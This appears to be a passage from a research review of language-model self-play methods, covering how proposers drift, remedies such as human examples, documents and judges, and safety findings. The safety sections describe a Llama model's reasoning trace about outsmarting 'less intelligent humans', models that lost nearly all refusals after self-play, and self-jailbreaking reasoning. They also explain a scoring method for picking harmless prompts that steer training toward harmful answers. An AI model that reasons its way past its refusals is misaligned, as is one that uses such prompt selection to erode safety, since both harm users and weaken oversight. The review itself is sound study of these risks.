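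A model can learn from problems it wrote itself partly because some questions are much easier to write and check than to solve. For example, a model can multiply two large prime numbers and ask for the factors. Practice on such questions can turn knowledge that is only implicit in the weights into a usable skill, provided that the solution has a pattern the solver can learn.

Liu and colleagues measure learnable structure with epiplexity, the measure that Dineen and colleagues later applied to R-Zero. In theory, it comes from finding the shortest complete description of a set of problems:

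total length = length of the model + length of the data when encoded with that model

The shortest description of the data consists of a model and a remainder that still looks random. Epiplexity is the length of the model. The split between the two parts depends on the model's size and computing budget, so a pattern that a large model can learn may look like noise to a small one.

Like Dineen and colleagues, they estimate it from the drop in a model's prediction error during training. If the model gives a token a probability of 1/8 before training on it and 1/2 at the end, the error falls from 3 bits to 1, so the token contributes 2 bits. They stop counting at the pass through the data with the shortest estimated total length, an estimate that takes account of errors on held-out puzzles.

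The first experiment used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to measure the epiplexity of puzzles from three proposers. Induction puzzles had much higher epiplexity than the other two types, and stronger proposers generally wrote puzzles with higher epiplexity. As the measuring model got larger, epiplexity rose and then fell, perhaps because the largest models memorised the puzzles.

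The second experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter model with Absolute Zero for nine iterations. The solver's rewards rose overall for all three puzzle types, but epiplexity fluctuated. For induction puzzles, it rose from 77,000 bits in the second iteration to about 459,000 in the third and fourth, then fell back to 77,000 in the fifth. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that rising rewards can mask instability in the amount of learnable information.

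However, the jumps may come from the measurement. Every induction value is close to either 76,000 or 460,000 bits, and the puzzles are unlikely to have alternated between two fixed states. The estimate grows with each pass through the data, so it could change a lot if the shortest description came from a slightly earlier or later pass. Publishing the estimate for every pass would show whether this happened.

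The rewards are a clearer sign of trouble. For abduction puzzles, the solver's average reward rose from 0.15 to 0.94, while the proposer's fell from −0.15 to −0.46. Under Absolute Zero's published reward rules, the solver must have been right at least 96 per cent of the time by the end, so it found the puzzles it practised on very easy. At least 46 per cent of the proposer's puzzles must have been unusable because they failed the validity check, since a valid puzzle never earns less than 0.

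Liu and colleagues say that the solver's ability declined, but they compare epiplexity with rewards rather than with scores on a fixed test, so their experiment can't show whether progress stopped when epiplexity fell. Higher epiplexity also doesn't guarantee progress. In Dineen and colleagues' experiments, vocabulary dropout raised epiplexity for both model sizes, but the stronger setting improved only the larger solver. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that learnable information may not be useful for the task, and that few researchers have tested the measure.

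### Does the starting model set the limit?

Chae and colleagues propose a limit on self-play that has little to do with drift. They argue that self-play mostly makes a model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, so progress must stop once the model gives them reliably.

They test this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. To estimate it, they sample n attempts at a problem, where n is at least k, and count the number c that are correct. Then:

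pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the chance that all the chosen attempts are wrong.

Suppose a starting model solves one problem in 10 per cent of attempts and another in 2 per cent. After training, it solves the first in 60 per cent of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) rises from 6 to 30 per cent. But if each model gets 100 attempts per problem, the average chance of solving a problem at least once is about 93 per cent for the starting model and 50 per cent for the trained one. Training has made the model more reliable on average, but it can solve fewer problems.

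Chae and colleagues compared Absolute Zero's 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter coding models with their starting models on coding and mathematics tests. The trained models did better when given few attempts per problem, but the starting models caught up and moved ahead when given many. These results suggest that self-play added little to the range of problems the models could solve. They don't establish that it reduced that range, because the starting models' lead with many attempts was not statistically significant.

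In theory, each update multiplies the probability of an answer by a factor that depends on its reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. An answer that starts with a probability of zero therefore stays at zero. New questions don't help, because the same rule applies to the answers to every question.

Taken literally, this excludes almost nothing, because a language model normally gives every possible text some tiny probability. Chae and colleagues therefore add a second version, in which one update can increase the total probability of very unlikely answers only by a limited factor. But these increases compound, so a 10 per cent increase per update would multiply a probability by about 190 million over 200 updates. The argument also treats each question separately, whereas practice on one problem can change a model's answers to others, which is how easier problems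 could help it learn to solve harder ones.

In practice, training can't directly reward a correct answer that the solver never produces. Chae and colleagues list several ways around this limit, including deliberate exploration, data from another source, and a larger model or one with tools.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* later provided some evidence that self-play can go further. Its full system proved more theorems than the untrained model with repeated sampling, and nearly 10 per cent of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never proved. Part of that advantage may come from extra attempts, since the self-play run generated about 8 million outputs and the ordinary run 4 million. The proposer was also given the unproved theorems, which came from an existing dataset, and a version without them had no advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning.

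## Can human examples, documents or a judge keep the problems on course?

Human examples, documents and judges can each limit some kinds of drift, but no experiment has shown that any of them controls difficulty, variety, subject matter and correctness together. Most experiments measured the solver's scores carefully but only one or two properties of the problems.

Memory and coverage rewards, along with vocabulary dropout, push the proposer to vary its questions, and validity gates reject broken ones. Human examples, documents and judges instead add information about what a good problem or answer looks like.

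### R-Few: human questions in the prompt

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* describes R-Few, a modified version of R-Zero. R-Few takes its human questions from WebInstruct, a collection of about 232,000 questions and answers mined from the web. It uses a random 1 or 5 per cent of them, roughly 2,300 or 11,600 questions.

The human questions enter training in two places. Each time the proposer writes a question, its prompt includes zero to five of them, chosen at random, with an instruction not to feel limited by them. The solver also trains on the human questions directly, mixed with the proposer's. Both kinds must fall within a difficulty band of 30 to 70 per cent, and the human ones get extra weight because there are so few.

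The paper also describes a reward for staying close in meaning to the human questions, but this term is missing from both the published formula and algorithm. Without it, a valid question earns the same reward as in R-Zero. If the formula is right, the human questions influence the proposer mainly through its prompt.

To see what the examples changed, the researchers reran R-Zero and compared its questions with R-Few's over the course of training. They measured variety by the range of two-word phrases. R-Zero's score fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps, then rose again as its questions rapidly got longer. Longer questions contain more distinct phrases even if their content is no more varied, so the researchers don't count this as a recovery. R-Few's variety and question length stayed fairly stable.

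Questions from both R-Zero and R-Few became harder for Qwen3-8B-Base, whose answers were checked against Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The researchers attribute R-Zero's increase in difficulty to wordiness and R-Few's to deeper reasoning. This explanation is plausible but untested. They could have compared questions of the same length, or had a model shorten R-Zero's questions and checked whether they became easier. The test also can't distinguish hard questions from broken ones.

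In Dineen and colleagues' rerun of R-Zero, the proposer drifted towards simple word problems instead. The two groups used different training settings, so the proposer may not always drift in the same direction.

The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks, five in mathematics and four in general reasoning.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
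| R-Few, 1% of WebInstruct | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of WebInstruct | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, all of WebInstruct | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With the larger model, R-Few slightly outscored General-Reasoner, which trained on 20 times as many human questions. That lead depends on the small AMC test. General-Reasoner was ahead by an average of 0.1 points on the other eight benchmarks.

A more serious gap is that no version trained the solver on the sampled human questions alone. R-Few's advantage over R-Zero may come partly from a steadier proposer and partly from several thousand good questions with trustworthy answers. Training the proposer did matter, since the larger model's mathematics average fell from 71.0 to 68.0 without it. But that test kept the human examples, so it doesn't show what they contributed.

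Choosing the examples gives people back some influence over the subject matter. When the researchers drew human questions from a single field, the solver usually improved most in that field. They suggest developers could use this to steer self-play. However, the solver also practised on those human questions, so its scores don't show that the proposer's questions moved towards the chosen field.

### SPICE: documents that the solver can't see

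*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the proposer a passage of text for every question. The passages come from a collection of 20,000 documents, half mathematical and half chosen for general reasoning. The proposer writes either a four-option multiple-choice question or a short-answer question, and takes the correct answer from the passage. The solver receives only the question.

One network plays both roles, so without the passage the proposer would have no information that the solver lacks. It could write questions beyond the solver's ability, but it would often get the answers wrong too. With the passage, the proposer can look up an answer that the solver has to recall or work out. A question can then be hard for the solver and still have a correct answer key. Each new passage also supplies a subject, regardless of which subjects the proposer used most often before.

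In one published example, the proposer was given a passage about the scale of the solar system. Early in training, it generated a question about the diameter of the Moon, which the passage states. Later, it used the same passage to generate a question about a distant planet whose moon exactly covers its star during an eclipse. The solver must calculate the planet's distance from the star using the sizes of the moon and star and the moon's distance from the planet. The calculation gives about 149.7 million kilometres, and the correct option is 149.6 million.

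The later question requires more reasoning, but its correct option is also the real distance from the Earth to the Sun, so a solver that recognises the number can skip the calculation.

SPICE's validity check requires only that the software can read the question and answer. It doesn't test whether the passage supports the answer, which *Search Self-play* tests by giving its solver the documents. The proposer's reward provides some protection against wrong answer keys, because it peaks at 1 when half of the solver's eight answers match the key and is only about 0.04 when none do.

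Multiple-choice questions weaken this protection because the solver can match a wrong answer key by luck. If the solver guesses at random among four options, the proposer still gets an average reward of about 0.68, compared with about 0.91 for a sound question that the solver gets right half the time.

To measure difficulty, Liu and colleagues froze the solver at training step 200 and gave it questions that successive proposers had written from the same pool of 128 documents. Its success rate fell from 55 to 35 per cent. Since the solver and the documents stayed the same, the questions must have changed. They may have become harder, or more of their answer keys may have been wrong. The published results don't include the accuracy of the keys or the variety of the questions.

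Training with SPICE raised the solver's average score on eleven benchmarks from 35.8 to 44.9 for Qwen3-4B-Base, compared with 39.5 for R-Zero and 40.7 for Absolute Zero. In a separate comparison, SPICE reached 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them.

Removing the documents takes away both the topics and the source of the answers. Giving the proposer only each document's title would keep the topics but not the source of the answers, which would help show which of the two matters more.

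Another of the paper's comparisons is hard to trust. Liu and colleagues report that SPICE does worse with Absolute Zero's reward than with its own. But the scores listed for SPICE with Absolute Zero's reward match those of the original Absolute Zero system to one decimal place on all eleven benchmarks. The original system trains on Python puzzles rather than documents, so one set of scores is probably a copy of the other.

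Solvers scored higher with a proposer that adapts to them than with a stronger but fixed one. When Liu and colleagues gave the documents to a fixed 32-billion-parameter proposer, the 4-billion-parameter solver averaged 43.0 and the 8-billion-parameter solver 45.6. With SPICE's own trained proposer, they averaged 44.9 and 48.7.

People influence SPICE's problems by choosing the library:

| Documents | Mathematics | General reasoning |
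|---|---|---|
| Mathematical only | 53.4 | 29.8 |
| General only | 44.4 | 37.0 |
| Both | 50.6 | 35.0 |

This is better evidence of steering than R-Few's experiment. The solver never sees the documents, so the choice of library can affect the solver only through the questions.

**Giving both roles a search engine.** *Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026) lets both the proposer and the solver search Wikipedia. Both can reach the same text, but the proposer has already found the pages that lead to the answer. The system describes questions by their number of hops, or linked facts the solver has to find. To answer "Where was the director of this film born?", for example, the solver must first identify the director.

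Yue and colleagues found that earlier self-play methods mostly produced one-hop questions, so they set the proportions themselves. Of every ten questions, four have one hop, three have two, two have three and one has four. This gives people direct control over the questions' structure, but the exact proportions made only a small difference. With equal numbers of each kind, the 3-billion-parameter solver averaged 31.4 per cent instead of 32.6, and the 7-billion-parameter solver averaged 36.8 instead of 37.2.

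The smaller solver almost matched a search model trained on human questions, which scored 32.7 per cent. A version of R-Zero with the same search tool reached 25.6 per cent. But progress soon stopped, even with all of Wikipedia to draw on. The larger solver's average fell from 37.2 to 36.0 per cent in the third iteration, and further iterations brought little or no improvement for either size. Yue and colleagues report that technical faults in handling long exchanges with the search tool were more common with the larger model. Those faults, rather than harmful drift in the questions, could explain its decline.

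### Self-guidance: scoring the problems themselves

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* uses two safeguards against drift in its theorems. The proposer starts each new theorem from a target that the solver hasn't yet proved, and a guide then scores that new theorem.

Without the guide, the theorems began to drift towards long conclusions joined by "or" after about 4 million generated outputs. The share with an "or" in the conclusion rose above 80 per cent, compared with less than 10 per cent among the targets, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of the targets'. With the guide, both measures stayed close to those of the targets.

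The guide is a copy of the starting model. It rates three things:

- how relevant the theorem is to its target, from 0 to 5
- how complex the conclusion is, from 0 to 4
- whether any premises are redundant, with 1 for yes and 0 for no

These ratings give a score of up to 8:

guide score = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

If complexity is rated 3 or 4, the score is 0 regardless of the other ratings. The proposer's reward is the guide score multiplied by 1 minus the solver's success rate. The reward is 0 if the solver never proves the theorem or if the theorem is among the easiest 30 per cent in the batch.

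Suppose a theorem has a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and no redundant premises, and the solver proves it in two of eight attempts. The guide score is 6, so the reward is 6 × 0.75, or 4.5, before the system rescales the batch. If the proposer put the same idea in a long list of alternatives, raising the complexity to 3, the reward would be 0.

The formula penalizes complexity much more than irrelevance. A theorem "not at all related" to its target gets a relevance of 1. If it is also simple and has no redundant premises, it scores 4, half the maximum. The guide also has no rating for contradictory premises. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the Lean proof checker would accept a proof of such a theorem whatever its conclusion.

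Human taste affects these ratings through the guide's instructions. The researchers ran a long trial, read the theorems it produced, and told the guide to mark down the faults they found. The final instructions explicitly mention chains of alternatives. The main experiment therefore shows that a guide can suppress a fault people have already noticed, but not that it would catch a new one.

The guide stays fixed while the proposer learns, so the proposer could eventually find theorems that the guide scores too highly. The guide's scores stayed high in the main run, but they would also stay high if the proposer had learned to exploit it. The stable length and form of the conclusions are better evidence because they don't depend on those scores. The researchers expect that the hardest problems will need a guide that also learns, perhaps by being trained to give high scores to theorems that soon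 led to a proof of their target.

After 6.3 million outputs, the 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more of the target theorems than a related 671-billion-parameter model did in four attempts at each. The smaller model had been practising on those theorems throughout, so this comparison doesn't mean it was the better prover in general.

The targets seem to have contributed more than the guide, since removing the guide alone did little harm and removing both eliminated the benefit of self-play. The proposer's theorems also seem to have worked as stepping stones. In the training records, as the solver got closer to proving a target, more of the theorems derived from that target were suitable for training. But a solver that was improving for any other reason would also prove more of them.

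### J-Zero: a judge that learns alongside the solver

The judge in *J-Zero* scores the solver's answers rather than the proposer's problems. This allows self-play on open-ended requests whose results no program can check, such as planning a family trip to Paris or describing a character for a novel.

The method's main experiments start with an 8-billion-parameter judge model already trained to score answers, although the method's full name includes "from Zero data". Self-play therefore relies from the start on outside judgements about what makes a good answer. People also influence the subject matter through the proposer's prompt, which lists kinds of request and limits mathematics, logic and other reasoning problems to about one in six.

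J-Zero rewards the proposer more when the solver's answers score badly, and its only validity check is whether the request appears between the required tags, so an impossible request can receive a high reward. J-Zero then trains the solver on the requests whose answers varied most in score, which should remove many of the impossible ones.

After each round of solver training, the judge learns from pairs of answers. Which answer is labeled better depends on how the models produced the two answers, not on the judge's own scores. In half of the pairs, the solver's answer is labeled better than the proposer's, because only the solver has been trained to answer. In the other half, the models break the request into smaller tasks, solve each one and combine the results, and the combined answer is labeled better than the solver's single attempt.

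These labels were often wrong at first. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the answers without knowing which model had produced them. In the first iteration, it agreed with 87.9 per cent of the first kind of label but only 21.1 per cent of the second. Since training used equal numbers of each, only about 55 per cent of the labels the judge first trained on were right by this standard. Later, agreement settled at about 66 per cent for the first kind and rose to between 70 and 80 per cent for the second.

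The judge also changes during training, but it improved on RM-Bench, an outside test of how often a judge prefers the better of two answers. Its accuracy rose from 92.6 to 94.0 per cent over ten iterations. The largest gain, from 85.1 to 89.9 per cent, was on pairs in which the worse answer is presented more elaborately, which suggests that the judge became less influenced by style.

But RM-Bench can't detect every kind of drift that would affect the proposer. It tests how the judge ranks answers, whereas the proposer's reward depends on how high the scores are. The judge's training pairs always contain two answers to the same request. If the judge lowered its scores for all poems by the same amount, its rankings and training loss wouldn't change, but the proposer would get more reward for requesting poems. Researchers could check for this by having the judge rescore a fixed set of requests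 and answers after every iteration, then comparing the average scores for each topic.

Training the judge helped the solver. With the 4-billion-parameter model, J-Zero averaged 54.4 on tasks with checkable answers and 20.8 on open-ended tasks, compared with 52.7 and 16.4 when the judge stayed frozen. The two versions improved at a similar rate for three iterations. The version with the frozen judge then levelled off, while J-Zero was still improving after ten.

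The researchers conclude that the solver had reached the limit of what the frozen judge could distinguish. The timing fits this explanation, but they didn't track the variety or validity of the requests, so a change in the problems could also have contributed. The gains were much smaller with a Llama model, at 1.9 points on checkable tasks and 0.4 on open-ended ones.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid using a judge in *G-Zero*. They argue that a judge limits how good the solver can become and encourages the solver to exploit the judge's preference for certain styles. Their proposer writes a request together with a hint. The proposer's reward increases as the hint makes the solver's original answer less probable, and the solver then learns to prefer the answer it gives with the hint.

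That reward measures how much a hint changes the answer, not whether the hint improves it, so a misleading hint could receive a high reward. G-Zero discards the half of the pairs with the largest changes before training the solver, which may remove some misleading hints. Over two rounds, the average score of Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 34.0 to 35.4. In J-Zero's comparison of the two methods, G-Zero peaked after two iterations and finished well behind J-Zero.

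### Costs and remaining weaknesses

| System | What people supply | Main extra cost | What was measured about the problems | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Few | 2,300 to 11,600 questions with answers | Collecting the questions | Variety of wording, length and difficulty | Answers may still be wrong |
| SPICE | 20,000 documents | Up to 1,024 attempts per document to write a valid question | Difficulty for a fixed solver | The passage may not support the answer |
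| Dr. Zero | Wikipedia, a search engine and a fixed mix of hops | Many searches by both roles | Solver success rates during training | Little progress after two or three iterations |
| Self-guidance | 3,323 target theorems and scoring instructions | A guide's rating for every theorem | Length and form of conclusions, and how many the solver could prove | Faults that the instructions don't mention |
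| J-Zero | A ready-made judge and a list of request types | Training a third model | Nothing directly | Impossible requests and shifts in the judge's scores |

Dr. Zero saves some computation by comparing questions with the same number of hops, instead of writing several questions from each starting prompt. It therefore needs six model runs per prompt instead of 20. Self-guidance needs the most specialised setting, because it relies on Lean to check every proof.

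The scores don't show which remedy is best. The R-Few paper lists SPICE 0.7 points ahead with the 4-billion-parameter model and R-Few 1.3 points ahead with the 8-billion-parameter one, but its SPICE scores come from the SPICE paper. The two papers' AMC scores for the untrained 8-billion-parameter model differ by 4 points, so their tests weren't identical.

Checking SPICE's answer keys would take little work. A strong model could read the passages behind a few hundred questions from early and late in training and judge whether each answer follows. R-Zero's pseudo-labels became less accurate with each iteration. If SPICE's keys stayed accurate while its questions got harder, that would be good evidence that documents prevent this kind of drift, which is one of the most damaging.

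## What do the troubling reasoning traces show about safety?

The troubling traces show little about safety, because nobody has reported how often they occur or whether the model that wrote them behaves worse. Benchmarks of harmful requests are more informative. On these, four other models gave unsafe answers more often after Absolute Zero training than before, but it is unclear whether the self-proposed problems caused the change.

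### The "uh-oh moment"

Zhao and colleagues noticed worrying text in the reasoning traces of Llama-3.1-8B, the only Llama model they trained with Absolute Zero, and called it the "uh-oh moment". Their published example, from training step 132, is three sentences long. It begins with a plan for an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted Python function" to keep "machine learning models such as Snippi" guessing. The stated aim is "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", and the example ends with "This is for the brains behind the future."

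Out of context, this sounds like a machine plotting against people. But the trace plans a new puzzle, so it almost certainly comes from the model's work as proposer. People wrote the instruction for that role, and much of the trace follows it closely:

| Instruction written by people | Trace at step 132 |
|---|---|
| "demands deep algorithmic reasoning to deduce the output from the input" | "extremely difficult to deduce the output from the input" |
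| The input goes to "a test subject" | The targets are "machine learning models" and "your peers" |
| "meant to be an I.Q. test" | "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans" |
| The program should be challenging and creative | "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted" |
| No counterpart | "the brains behind the future" |

The phrase "deduce the output from the input" appears in the instruction for deduction puzzles but not for the other two types, so the trace probably belongs to a deduction puzzle.

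The trace also reads as if someone were setting the model a task, since it starts with the command "Design" and mentions "your peers". The model may simply have restated its instruction in more colourful language. The name "Snippi", which Zhao and colleagues don't explain, resembles "snippet", a word that appears throughout the instruction.

In this setting, outsmarting a solver means writing a puzzle that it gets wrong. The instruction also mentions an I.Q. test, which encourages comparisons of intelligence. But it does not rank humans below machines, so the model added that ranking.

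Zhao and colleagues report "several instances" of troubling reasoning traces, all from the Llama model. They conclude that self-play still needs oversight and recommend further research on safety. They don't say how many traces they found, how many they read, or whether the untrained model writes similar things.

Without those numbers, "several" doesn't show how common the troubling traces are. The model writes up to 192 proposals per step, 64 for each puzzle type, so by step 132 it could have written about 25,000. Ten troubling traces among 25,000 would be one in 2,500, but ten among the first hundred that someone happened to read would be much more worrying.

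The published example also leaves out the program that followed the trace, so readers can't tell whether the function was convoluted, passed the validity check or defeated the solver. The omission matters because a trace can be a poor guide to what the model does next. The same Llama model still gave the right answer after writing the trace that changed "code" to "codecandide".

### Three explanations for the trace

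The model may have been playing a role that the instruction suggested. People told it to write a difficult I.Q. test for a test subject, and it wrote like a boastful puzzle-setter. This explains most of the wording without assuming that the model changed during training.

The text may also come from pretraining. Llama-3.1-8B was trained on human writing that presumably includes contests for the most confusing program and stories about machines that outwit people. This could explain the parts of the trace that have no counterpart in the instruction. It could also explain why the Qwen models, which were trained on different text, produced no reported examples. But with only one Llama model in the comparison, other differences between the models could be responsible.

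These two explanations are compatible, since an instruction can prompt a model to reproduce a style it learned in pretraining.

More worryingly, the proposer's reward may have strengthened a disposition to defeat others. Reinforcement learning changes the probability of the whole response, including the reasoning trace. Suppose proposals for deduction puzzles earn an average reward of 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.3. A puzzle that the solver gets right in one of eight attempts earns 0.875, which gives the response a score of about +1.6. Training then makes both the puzzle and any boast in the reasoning before it more likely, whether or not the boast helped.

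This process would make boasts more common only if they accompanied well-rewarded puzzles more often than other text does. That is possible, because planning a "ludicrous" function might lead to a harder one. But it might also lead to a function that crashes or that the solver never gets right, and neither earns a positive reward. Absolute Zero has no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so if boasting did lead to higher rewards, nothing would directly counteract its increase.

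Researchers could separate these explanations by counting troubling traces from the untrained Llama model and the trained one, each with the original instruction and with a plain one that doesn't mention I.Q. tests or test subjects. They would also need a version that trains only as a solver, because its traces could change without any reward for proposing. The explanations predict different results:

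| Main cause | Effect of training | Effect of the plain instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Little change | Troubling traces mostly disappear |
| Pretraining text | Little change | They remain about as common |
| Proposer's reward | They become more common, but not in the solver-only version | Some remain in the trained model |

The people who label the traces shouldn't know which model wrote them. If the starting rate were one in 2,500, detecting a doubling reliably would take about 60,000 proposals from each model. Generating that many is feasible for a model of this size. The 256 triplets that the untrained model writes to fill the first buffers are far too few to measure a rate this low.

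Even if the reward made such traces more common, the model might only have learned to write boasts in its plans. To find out whether the boasts affect its programs, researchers could delete them from the traces, let the model continue, and compare the difficulty of the resulting programs. To find out whether the model has a broader tendency to deceive or harm people, they would have to test it on tasks unrelated to writing puzzles that give it a chance to do so.

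*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) gives a good reason to test behaviour separately from reasoning traces. It studies models that learned to reason from harmless material and then began to reason their way out of refusing harmful requests. After added safety training with as few as 50 examples, one model became much safer without losing its reasoning ability. But about 37 per cent of its safe responses still contained arguments for helping. A researcher who read only those traces would have wrongly concluded that the model was about to comply.

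### Safety scores before and after Absolute Zero

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested behaviour directly by comparing four of Zhao and colleagues' published Absolute Zero models with their starting models on harmful requests. All four were Qwen models, so the tests don't cover the Llama model that wrote the troubling trace.

The first three benchmarks in the table have 400, 300 and about 21,300 requests, and their scores are the percentage of answers that an automatic judge classed as safe. RedCode-Gen has 160 requests for malicious code, and its score is the percentage that the model refused. Shao and colleagues ran it only on the coding models.

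| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| 14B base | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| 7B coding | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| 14B coding | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All 14 scores fell. The smallest declines on HarmBench and HEx-PHI could be due to chance, since those benchmarks have only a few hundred requests. The declines on SALAD-Bench, of 5.7 to 9.4 points, are far too large to be due to chance.

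The largest change was on RedCode-Gen, where the 7-billion-parameter coding model refused 50 of the 160 requests before self-play and only one afterwards. Absolute Zero trains a model to answer coding prompts and never rewards it for declining one. The refusal rate doesn't measure how harmful the code was, because even irrelevant or useless code counts as a failure to refuse. The results therefore show that the models almost stopped refusing, but not that they became better at writing malware.

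HEx-PHI scoring is more lenient. GPT-4.1 rates each answer from 1 to 5, and Shao and colleagues count everything below 5 as safe. An answer can contain prohibited material and still get a 4, so some of the answers counted as safe may have been unsafe.

Shao and colleagues also ran Absolute Zero themselves on the two 7-billion-parameter models and tested them on HarmBench every ten steps. The safe rate fell gradually over 200 steps, which makes it less likely that the decline comes from a quirk of the final published models.

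The starting models were base models, which had not had the later training that usually teaches a chat model to refuse harmful requests. Even before self-play, they gave unsafe answers to about a third of HarmBench's requests. They had little safety training to lose, so losing it doesn't explain these results very well. Shao and colleagues suggest this explanation, arguing that safety training is often shallow and that later training easily overwrites it, which may be true of chat models.

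The same paper tested SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising on increasingly difficult tasks that another model sets. After training, SEAgent completed 55.3 per cent of a set of 140 risky tasks unsafely, up from 39.5 per cent before. The share rose from 18.2 to 71.4 per cent for tasks involving phishing websites but fell from 44.4 to 12.5 per cent for those involving CAPTCHAs. The set covers ten categories, so these two changes are each based on only a handful of tasks and are less reliable than the overall increase.

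### Did the self-proposed problems cause the decline?

Shao and colleagues searched the 7-billion-parameter coding model's Absolute Zero training data for an obvious cause of the model's decline in safety. The problems and solutions were ordinary coding exercises with no explicitly harmful content, so the model didn't become less safe by practising harmful tasks.

Shao and colleagues then trained a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate the correct solutions that the self-play model had produced during its training. The copy's safe rate fell from 70.5 per cent to 52.25 per cent, compared with 63.5 per cent after self-play. They take this as a sign that pressure to do well on a task may be a root cause of the decline.

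The experiment also shows that the decline can happen without the proposer's reward or reinforcement learning, because the copy had neither and did worse. But the copy still trained on self-proposed problems, so the result doesn't show whether human-written problems would have been safer.

The evidence lacks a comparison with a model trained by reinforcement learning on human-written coding problems, from the same starting point and for the same number of steps. If that model's safety scores fell just as much, the cause would be narrow training in general, not the model's choice of problems. Suitable models may already exist, since Zhao and colleagues compared their benchmark results with those of several models trained on human-written problems, including one that started from the same Qwen coding model and another from Llama-3.1-8B. Running the safety benchmarks on these models would require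 no new training, though their training settings would not match exactly.

Research on ordinary training has found mixed effects on safety. According to *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025), reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can improve reasoning without making a model less safe, at least under certain assumptions. If that holds for the Qwen base models, something particular to Absolute Zero must explain the decline. *Self-Jailbreaking*, however, found that models became less safe after harmless reasoning training that involved no proposer, so self-proposed problems are not the only possible cause.

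Extra training can reverse part of the damage. Shao and colleagues took the 7-billion-parameter base model after self-play and trained it on 1,000 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair safer than the other. Its HarmBench score rose from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, compared with 64.0 before self-play. They describe the recovery as incomplete, but the remaining gap is only five requests out of 400. A larger benchmark would show whether any real difference remains. The extra training also depends on people's judgements about which answers are safe, so it brings back some of the human supervision that Absolute Zero was meant to avoid.

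### Harmless training examples with harmful effects

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) found a larger loss of safety in another kind of self-training. The method has no proposer, so the finding doesn't replicate the Absolute Zero results. The model first answers a prompt with extra text in its context, such as the word "Excellent". It then learns to give similar answers without that text, and the updated model supplies the answers for the next round.

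They trained two 14-billion-parameter models on just 20 harmful requests, all of which the models had initially refused or answered safely. With "Excellent" as the additional text, the share of unsafe questions answered on a separate benchmark rose from 31 to 97 per cent for Qwen3 and from 26 to 94 per cent for Phi-4. These figures come from the stage of training at which each model scored worst on two safety benchmarks combined, so they show how bad the effect can get rather than its usual size.

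Training on randomly generated harmless prompts did not have this effect. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues were able to find harmless prompts that did, by giving each candidate a score:

score = g · (θ′ − θ)

Here θ is the model's current weights and θ′ is its weights after one training update on the prompt. The vector g is the direction of weight change that would make harmful answers more likely relative to safe ones. A high score means training on the prompt would move the weights in roughly that direction. After training on the highest-scoring prompts, Qwen3 answered 83 per cent of the unsafe questions and Phi-4 answered 70 per cent.

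*CompassPlay* uses a similar calculation to find problems that help the solver, but the target here is harmful. Absolute Zero doesn't reward its proposers for finding such prompts, but its reward does favour certain kinds of puzzles, so they aren't a random sample of harmless text. Researchers could calculate this score for puzzles from different stages of training to see whether drift makes them more damaging.

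### Self-play that rewards safety

Self-play can also make a model safer if the reward includes safety. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained one model to play both an attacker and a defender. The attacker, a kind of proposer, rewrites a request to make it harder to handle safely, and the defender answers the rewritten request. A separate model judges whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the defender refused.

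The attacker gains whenever the defender loses. The defender loses reward for giving a harmful answer, answering a harmful request, or refusing a harmless one. Half of the original requests are harmless, because otherwise the defender could succeed by refusing everything. The attacker also earns a reward for keeping the original request's intent, so it can't win simply by turning a harmless request into a harmful one.

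Liu and colleagues prove that if a simplified version of this game reaches equilibrium, the defender will answer every possible prompt safely. The proof assumes that a refusal always earns the defender a reward of zero. If the defender gave an unsafe answer to some prompt, with a reward below zero, the attacker could send that prompt every time. The defender could then do better by refusing, so the game would not be at equilibrium.

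The guarantee depends on the judge, since "safe" means only that the judge gives the answer a reward of at least zero. Training may also never reach equilibrium, because the attacker, like Alice, may never find some of the defender's weaknesses.

The method substantially improved the models' resistance to harmful requests. Across nine measures, the average relative improvement ranged from 33 to 45 per cent for three Qwen models and one Llama model. On one set of disguised harmful requests, the Llama model's failure rate fell from 67.5 to 21.4 per cent. The trained models were still vulnerable to attacks planned over several turns of conversation. One such method succeeded against the Qwen models 62 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 76 to 88 per cent before training.

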